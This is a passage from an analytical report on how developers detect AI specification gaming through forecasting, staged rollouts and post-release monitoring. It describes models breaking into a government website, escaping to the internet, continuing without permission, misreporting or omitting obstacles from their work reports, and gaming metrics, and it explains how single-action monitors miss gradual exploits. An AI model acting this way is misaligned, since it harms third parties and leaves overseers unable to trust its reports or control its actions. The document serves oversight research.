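Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 0.1 per cent, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1 per cent. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. A straight line in *ψ* means that each further tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln *p* by a third again. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no risk above 1 per cent would therefore forecast a *p* of about 5 per cent for the riskiest query in 10,000, and about 13 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

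Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a behaviour that will appear daily from one that may never appear. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts overstated the risk more often than they understated it, with 34 per cent too low. Each forecast line is fitted to only ten queries, so a single unusual query can tilt it.

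The method needs a value of *p* for each query, and small values are expensive to measure by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then draw *k* replies *x* from the copy and correct for the bias:

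estimate of *p* = (1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × P_model(*x*) / P_copy(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose that half of the copy's replies are harmful, and that each of them is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the real model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 replies the copy supplies about 250 harmful ones to work with, whereas the real model would most likely supply none.

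On five fairly small open models, these estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy, the behaviour in their study closest to specification gaming, using two models and 20 leading questions. The method helped more there than with invented facts because sycophancy was rarer.

They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. With the model Phi-4, one harmful question had an estimated risk below 1 in a million, while a paraphrase had a risk of 19 per cent. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to a paraphrase. The estimates were more useful taken together, and those for 30 per cent of a set of paraphrases gave a good forecast of the worst risk among the other 70 per cent.

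Neither method solves the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing the queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues worked with fixed lists of questions, single replies and models that don't reason before answering. Their method also needs the model's weights, which most people outside the developer don't have.

Real openings could supply the missing distribution. Williams and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, oversampling the openings most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, much as Angell and colleagues do with replies. This would help with an exploit that is rare among the saved openings, but not with one that depends on a new tool no earlier user had, because the sample would contain no cases of it to reweight.

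## What staged rollouts can detect

In a staged rollout, developers usually give a new model to their own staff first, then add invited testers, then a small share of the public, and finally everyone else. Unlike users in saved conversations, these users can react to the new model, but the rollout can reveal only what they run into and what the developers measure.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three broader stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

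### What each stage contains

The stages differ in size, but also in how many of the five features of real use they contain.

| Feature | Staff | Invited testers | Small random share of the public | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools and permissions | Yes, the developer's own | Yes, those of the people invited | Yes | Yes |
| Long horizons | Yes | Yes, if testers bring real projects | Only for tasks shorter than the stage | Yes |
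| Unusual users | Hardly any | Few | Yes, in small numbers | Yes |
| Live feedback loops | Weak | Weak | Single users' reactions, but not a whole market's | Yes, given time |
| The public's task mix | No | No | Yes | Yes, though it keeps changing |

Staff use is most informative about how a model behaves with tools and on long tasks. OpenAI lets its employees give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which is more than many customers would allow. The company's long-running model misbehaved during staff use, before any customer had access to it. But people who work at an AI company know how chatbots go wrong, and they probably ask their assistant for help with code more often than with personal problems.

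Invited testers are often specialists or enthusiasts, and they know they are testing something. Releasing a model to a random share of the public avoids both problems. It also leaves a comparison group of people still using the old model, so the developer can tell whether a change in behaviour came from the new model or from something else, such as the start of the school year.

Even a rollout to a random share of users can miss a feedback loop that depends on how many people use the system. In German markets with two petrol stations, pricing software raised margins only when both stations had it. If a supplier gave the software to a random 1 per cent of stations, both stations would have it in only about 1 in 10,000 of these markets. Releasing it to every station in a few towns would be a much better test with the same number of customers, but the test would need to run for a long time because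 margins took about a year to rise.

### An invented rollout

Suppose a general-purpose assistant earns a point whenever the user says an answer is clear. People who read the assistant's language poorly account for 2 per cent of public use, and many of them say an answer is clear out of politeness. In 1 of every 200 sessions with these users, the assistant stops explaining and keeps asking whether the answer is clear until they agree. The developer's staff all read the language well and tell the assistant when an answer is unclear, so the exploit never occurs among them.

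In the earlier notation, *f* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.005, so the exploit occurs in 1 of every 10,000 public sessions. Among staff, *f* is zero, so the staff stage can't detect the exploit, however large that stage is.

Invited testers might help a little. If poor readers account for 0.1 per cent of the testers' use, a group with 5,000 sessions a day would produce one case every 40 days.

The developer then opens the assistant to 1 per cent of the public, or 100,000 sessions a day. This produces about 10 cases daily. If somebody who can act notices one case in ten, the developer can expect one notice a day, and after three days the chance of having noticed at least one is

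1 − *e*⁻³ ≈ 95 per cent.

If somebody notices a share *d* of cases, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of discovering the gaming after about 3/*d* cases, whatever the size of the stage. When *d* is 10 per cent, that is about 30 cases. At full release, with 10 million sessions and 1,000 cases a day, the developer would probably notice one within the hour, but about 30 cases would have occurred by then.

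A small stage therefore reduces only the harm done after discovery, because fewer cases occur while the developer works out what is wrong and withdraws the model. In the table, this is assumed to take two days.

| Share of the public | Cases a day | Time to a 95 per cent chance of noticing one | Cases by then | Further cases during the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 30 days | 30 | 2 |
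| 1 per cent | 10 | 3 days | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 43 minutes | 30 | 2,000 |

Starting with 1 per cent of the public instead of everyone prevents almost 2,000 cases. Starting with 0.1 per cent prevents only 18 more and takes 27 days longer. Very small stages are worth the wait mainly when each case is serious or the response is slow.

Responses can be much slower than detection. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone still has to decide to give that order.

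The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that noticing one case is enough, but a single odd transcript may look like an accident. If the developer acts only after three cases are noticed, the 1 per cent stage must last a little over six days, and produce about 63 cases, to give a 95 per cent chance of action. The calculation also assumes that somebody looks at individual cases. If users ordinarily make 1,000 complaints a day at this stage, the total usually varies by about 30 either way, so ten more would be hard to detect even if every case of the exploit led to a complaint.

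### When a rollout can replace a test

A developer can rely on a rollout instead of finding an exploit beforehand only if four conditions hold:

- the stage contains the feature that the exploit needs;
- the developer measures some outcome other than the proxy that the system is gaming;
- the harm done before discovery is tolerable;
- the developer can reverse the release.

If the developer of the invented assistant judges the rollout by how many users say the answers are clear, the exploit will look like an improvement, so the developer will expand the release. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o went wrong in this way. A better measure might be whether users ask the same question again the next day, or whether they can answer a short quiz on what they read.

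How much early harm is tolerable depends on the exploit, which the developer hasn't discovered yet. Leaving thirty people with a muddled idea of compound interest does modest harm, far less than leaving thirty companies without their accounts. A developer can limit the worst possible harm without knowing the exploit, for example by withholding permission to delete or make payments during the early stages. But exploits that need those permissions can't appear in those stages, so a clean record there is little evidence of what will happen once the developer grants them.

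Publishing a model's weights doesn't meet the condition of reversibility. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists publishing the weights as one of many forms of deployment, alongside API access, where the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and a corrected version helps only those who switch to it. The developer also can't see most of what people do with the copies, so it may not notice the exploit.

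OpenAI treated this difference as a reason for more testing in July 2025, when it delayed an open-weight model for the second time. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company needed time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that nobody can retract weights after their release. A developer could still run a staged rollout on its own servers before publishing the weights. That would catch exploits that ordinary chatbot use brings out, but not those that depend on what people build around their own copies of the model.

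Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo what it has already done. Closing the long-running model's GitHub posting didn't stop others from using its idea. OpenAI notes that one of the later record-setting entries came from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the posting and credited it.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from its use, and applying the lessons to the next one. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's 2025 argument for this approach in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden jump, and it withheld its early model GPT-2 partly for that reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the current system is the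 best available guide to the next, and the public gets time to adapt.

In its July 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It also reports, without giving figures, that when its models improved on evaluations built from real incidents, they behaved more safely in use. This is the most useful claim for iterative deployment, because it means that developers can use incidents from one group of users to protect the next.

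Thezvi accepts iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, but doubts that progress will stay continuous. Safeguards that worked on earlier models may fail without warning on a model with new capabilities, so the strategy is worthwhile only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop. He also distinguishes open from closed releases, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers has better options if something goes wrong.

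The long-running model behaved differently from its predecessors, so their good record was a poor guide to its behavior, but limited use by staff revealed the change.

Critics also object to who bears the risk. People in an early rollout stage may not know it, and third parties can't opt out by closing an account. OpenAI has sometimes been slow to disclose what its agents did to other people's systems. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package library. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

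Incidents that arose in training or testing undermine the idea that a stage with few users puts few people at risk, although ending staged rollouts would not have prevented them. In the hypothetical rollout, harm grows with the number of sessions because each case affects one user. But a single agent with internet access can affect many people who never used the product.

Supporters can reply that if no test contains the feature an exploit needs, someone has to encounter the exploit first, and 50 cases are better than 2,000. This is a good argument for releasing in stages rather than all at once, but a weaker one for releasing at all, because the developer could also wait, build a better simulation, or replay old conversations, none of which exposes anyone. Telling early users that they are in a trial and letting them opt out would answer part of the objection, but it would make the sample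 less representative and would not help third parties.

The developer also gains most from moving quickly. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson argues that a private company should not decide by itself whether to release a potentially dangerous product. In a staged rollout, the company loses sales during each stage while others suffer some of the early harm, so it has a reason to call that harm tolerable. Customers add to the pressure to move quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, users who had to wait were frustrated, and Altman apologised and promised wider access soon.

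### The Astra releases

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. In one new test, models attempted very hard tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, with nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went for the bait in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

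Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore did much of its search for problems before any outside stage began.

The outside release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". Access to the strongest cybersecurity features remained limited to a small group of testers.

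This order makes sense as protection against misuse, because it gives the most dangerous abilities to the people OpenAI trusts most. It is a much weaker test for specification gaming. Security organisations are not a random sample of users, their tasks differ from the public's, and a stage of a few days can reveal only exploits that appear quickly. For example, it would not have caught an assistant that exhausts polite people with poor reading skills.

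In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any rollout. It had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between a model that gives up when a task becomes difficult and one that persists beyond its authority. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for further training and planned to look for the cause of the behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

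Some of these faults are deception or over-persistence, not gaming. But the decision is good evidence against relying on rollouts alone, since the tests found the problems without exposing any customers to them. A public stage might have been worse at finding them, because a user who is falsely told that work is finished has little reason to complain until something breaks.

The successor came nearly two months later, on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API at the same time (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Staff had already used the models, and OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, but paying users got access all together instead of in successive groups.

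OpenAI released these models with a known fault close to specification gaming. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of reports on their work. These omissions make the work look better without improving it, although the published accounts don't establish that any reward caused the behavior. OpenAI said it was investigating. Wider use may not reveal much more, because the person reading the report usually doesn't know what is missing.

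GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. This makes test results weaker evidence and real use relatively more informative. But it is also a reason to allow less early harm, because the developer knows less about how the model will behave with its first users.

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 29 September, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, two days before it resumed the training it had paused that month. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.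 By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

The guidelines address specification gaming in training. They advise developers not to reward hacks, to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and to set limits on test recognition that, if exceeded, would block further progress. However, they do not cover internal or external deployment. A safety case for a rollout would instead need to argue that the stage contains the features an exploit might need, that its measures are independent of the rewards, and that the developer can stop the rollout in time.

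### The comparison with drugs

Drug trials have long missed some harms. Most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Uncommon or slow harms may therefore appear only when many more people take a drug for longer.

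In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Downing and colleagues tracked, for a median of 11.7 years, all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* (2017) reports that 32 per cent of the drugs had at least one later safety event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline for a decision. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for caution about hurrying the stages of a rollout.

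The 32 per cent figure counts new warnings as well as withdrawals. Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that most of the newly discovered risks were tolerable or manageable. The figure is not an estimate for AI models, but they present the same difficulty: small, short trials can miss rare and slow harms, even when the trials are careful.

Drug trials have protections that software rollouts often lack. Patients consent, researchers usually include a comparison group, and a regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell the drug. Unlike a drug, a model trained on users' reactions can also become better at producing the signs of success that its developer is watching.

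A large chatbot can accumulate more sessions in a morning than a drug trial has patients, so its developer can quickly detect fairly rare exploits if they are easy to notice. The developer can also withdraw a hosted model within a day. By contrast, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for medicines launched after 1960 and eventually withdrawn, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first reported adverse reaction and 10 years to withdrawal.

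More sessions per day do not make a slow harm appear any sooner. If an assistant leaves people less able to work without it after two years, a two-week rollout will not reveal this, however many users it has. Drug harms can also take years to find, but the drug stays the same in the meantime. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had some later safety action, and that the median time from approval to the first one was 2.2 years. OpenAI, by contrast, went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than eleven weeks. At that pace, a developer may replace the model several times before discovering a slow exploit, and will then have to work out whether the current version still has it.

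## What monitoring after release can detect

A rollout ends after days or weeks, but a developer can monitor real use for as long as it runs the model. This gives the developer time to find slow exploits and enough sessions to include rare ones. User reports, usage statistics, automated review of conversations and review of whole task records each miss different exploits, so what the developer finds depends on which of these it uses.

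### What each signal misses

A user report requires somebody to notice a problem, blame the system for it and write in. The accounting company's worn-out customers left because they were tired of writing in, so they will rarely report anything. People who enjoy flattery, or who still believe something false that a chatbot told them, don't notice a problem. If an agent harms somebody who doesn't use the product, that person may not know that an AI system was involved.

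Usage statistics cover all users, including those who never complain. Cursor's staff noticed one of Composer's exploits because the share of responses containing edits fell. But statistics are best at showing change, so an exploit that occurs at a steady rate from the first day becomes part of the baseline. A rare exploit is hidden by ordinary variation, as the ten extra complaints a day were in the invented rollout. If the statistic is also the proxy, as closed tickets are, the exploit will look like an improvement.

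In automated review, a language model reads conversations and flags those that match written instructions. It can pick out one conversation in thousands, but it mostly finds what its instructions describe. For example, OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 began doing it. A reviewer that reads one conversation at a time will also miss harm that is spread over many. Someone who gradually comes to consult a chatbot before every decision may leave 90 transcripts that are each harmless on their own.

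A full task record contains the original instruction, every action the agent took and every result it got back. For agents, this is usually the most informative signal, but it takes the most work to review and ends when the task does. The record can show that a program passed its tests, but not that the program failed under heavy traffic three months later.

### Why judging single actions fails

Suppose the accounting company asks an agent to reduce the number of overdue invoices. The agent lists the overdue invoices, looks up the customers' payment terms and changes them from 30 days to 90. Most of the invoices are no longer overdue, though nobody has paid. Accountants look up and change payment terms every day, so a monitor that checks one action at a time has no grounds for flagging any of these steps. A reviewer who sees the instruction and the changes together would probably spot the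 exploit at once. OpenAI added a monitor that reads whole sessions after its long-running model misbehaved in this gradual way.

Judging actions one at a time also produces more false alarms as tasks get longer. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will raise an alarm in 2 per cent of harmless tasks with 20 actions and in 39 per cent of those with 500. The developer can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real cases.

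A developer can review whole records only if it can assemble them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much this ability varies between products. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. But it cannot reliably tell which API requests from customers' own agents belong to the same session, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 API tool calls one at a time. The change to the payment terms would be much harder to recognise as an exploit from individual tool calls.

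### Finding 100 cases in a million sessions

Even a good monitor of whole sessions has trouble with rare exploits. Suppose a developer monitors 1 million sessions and an exploit occurs in 1 of every 10,000. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the sessions with the exploit and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will flag 90 sessions with the exploit and about 1,000 without it.

| | Sessions with the exploit | Sessions without it |
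|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The monitor catches most of the cases, but only 90 of its 1,090 or so alerts are real, which is about 8 per cent. In general, if *p* is the incidence, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

For a rare exploit, the false alarm rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would increase the share of alerts that are real to only about 9 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would increase it to 47 per cent.

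Human review is still feasible at these rates. If each alert takes five minutes to read, the whole batch takes about 91 hours, or roughly an hour for every real case. Reading all million sessions at the same pace would take more than 83,000 hours. The reviewers' attention may be a bigger problem than their time, because people who have just dismissed eleven false alarms may also dismiss the twelfth alert when it is real. If they wrongly dismiss a third of the real alerts, the developer finds 60 cases instead of 90.

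Automatic stopping is harder to justify, because it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions to stop 90 bad ones. It is worthwhile only if stopping a real case prevents more than 11 times the harm a mistaken stop causes. Stopping an agent that is about to delete a company's accounts easily meets that condition, especially if the stop is only a pause until the user confirms. Stopping a support chat that might be about to tire the user out probably doesn't, and the developer would do better to collect those alerts and fix the model.

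A second monitor could check the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would keep 81 of the real alerts and about one of the false ones. But two language models with similar training are likely to make errors on the same sessions, so the improvement would be smaller.

The developer also can't easily find out how many cases the monitor misses. The ten missed cases are among nearly 999,000 unflagged sessions, or about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of those sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Developers can instead measure sensitivity on planted or known cases, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but the result may not hold for unfamiliar exploits.

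### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's study shows how much human supervision agents get in ordinary use, though it does not measure how sensitive a monitor is. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted) lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for a long exploit. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A user who returns after 45 minutes sees the result and perhaps a summary, and must decide whether to read the rest.

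Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because they watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of approving every action beforehand.

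That is plausible, but it doesn't show that users catch gaming. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. A user who sees the number of overdue invoices fall has no reason to interrupt, even if the agent gamed that number.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic presents these stops as a useful form of oversight but acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. Asking needless questions was one of Composer's exploits, so measuring how often an agent asks for help can't distinguish caution from gaming.

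On the API, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Overall, 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible. A developer who paused agents only before irreversible actions would therefore interrupt fewer than 1 in 100 actions. This would protect against the worst accidents, but it would not stop the agent in the invoice example, because a change to payment terms is reversible.

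These percentages are estimates. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The staff also could not tell whether some actions were real. Many of the apparent data thefts, for example, were probably evaluations.

### The delay in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had difficulty finding the figure, got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model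 accessed anybody's medical records.

The break-in happened during internal training and evaluation, and the published accounts mention no score that it raised, so it is not clearly specification gaming. It is useful here because unusually precise dates are available, some from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) and others from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

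| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gains access | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff begin to deal with the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the site is vulnerable | 89 |

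Detection delay is the time between the first occurrence of a behavior and its discovery by someone able to act. The delay was about eight weeks for OpenAI, which could restrain its model, and about twelve for Services Australia, which could repair the website. The extra month came from OpenAI's decision to wait before informing the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI then sent its notice to an address meant for tips from the public, which added another day and a half.

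Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the break-in as it happened. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July led the company to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

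OpenAI already had the evidence in its records, but nobody had searched them for this purpose. The retrospective review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. According to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks*, agents in a second case from June obtained non-public data on bushfires from a New South Wales government website, and OpenAI attributed its late report to the volume of data it had to examine.

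OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. That is believable, since running commands on a government server is fairly distinctive. But the company responsible made this judgement afterwards about one known case, so it provides little evidence that monitoring would detect exploits that look like ordinary work.

### Limits on what a monitor sees

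A monitor can find exploits only in the traffic it examines. Like OpenAI's replays, it may have to exclude business customers and people who withhold permission. If a monitor detects 90 per cent of exploits in the sessions it examines, and it examines a random two thirds of all sessions, it will catch 60 cases in 100. But excluded traffic is rarely random, and the monitor will miss any exploit that occurs only there. Anthropic's study shows that automated analysis can produce statistics while protecting privacy, but staff who can't open a suspicious session can't easily check whether an alert is real.

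A monitor can also share the proxy's blind spot. If the accounting company uses a language model to judge from each transcript whether the customer was satisfied, the model may count customers who quietly give up as successes, just as the ticket system does, because they write nothing angry. The grader in one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in October had a similar blind spot and accepted improperly obtained answers. More transcripts will not correct this kind of mistake, so the accounting company needs evidence from outside them. For instance, it could telephone 50 of the customers who went silent and ask whether their invoices print.

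Many monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, which helps when the same action could have a good or a bad explanation. An agent might extend payment terms because customers are struggling or because doing so reduces the number of overdue invoices, and its reasoning may show which. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts became less accurate when they hid the reasoning. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which makes relying on written reasoning riskier.

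Losing the ability to read a model's reasoning probably matters less for detecting gaming than for detecting deception. If the invoices are still unpaid, a reviewer can see from the accounts that the agent defeated the purpose of its task, whatever it was thinking. Even when reviewers can read the reasoning, it may not mention a habit that training has reinforced, such as Composer's broken tool calls.

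Finally, monitoring is limited by how quickly staff can respond. According to the documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the Medicare break-in happened at around four to five in the morning, Australian time. Staff who received an alert would have had to respond almost immediately to limit it. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. This prevents the harm without anyone having to detect it, but it also makes those environments less like deployment, so exploits that need a live website can now appear only elsewhere.

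### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring. Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act), and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). Wide use alone does not make a general chatbot or coding agent high-risk, and the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The accounting company's support assistant would most likely fall outside both articles.

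Article 72 requires providers to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout an AI system's lifetime (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*). A provider that only waits for complaints would not meet this standard. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies with the Act.

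According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the official explanation of this duty, monitoring should help address risks from systems that keep learning after release and, where relevant, include their interaction with other AI systems. Both purposes are relevant to gaming. German petrol stations showed why interaction matters, although pricing software is not obviously high-risk. The recital also excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities, so monitoring will miss some traffic here too.

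Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred as soon as the provider has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if somebody has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Many exploits would never have to be reported, since a few thousand exhausted customers,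 for example, would not count as a serious incident under the Act.

All these limits start when an incident is discovered, so they shorten the time between discovery and disclosure but not the time before discovery. The Act did not cover the Medicare break-in, but a 15-day limit starting at its discovery on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The limit would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery.

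It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new schedule concerns sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a register of regulations, accordingly lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I.

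However, the postponed sections include section 1 of the third chapter, which determines which systems count as high-risk, and section 2, which sets the requirements that providers must monitor those systems against. A provider could therefore argue that until these sections apply, it has no high-risk system to monitor and no requirements to monitor it against. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, according to *Article 72*, an online guide to the provision.
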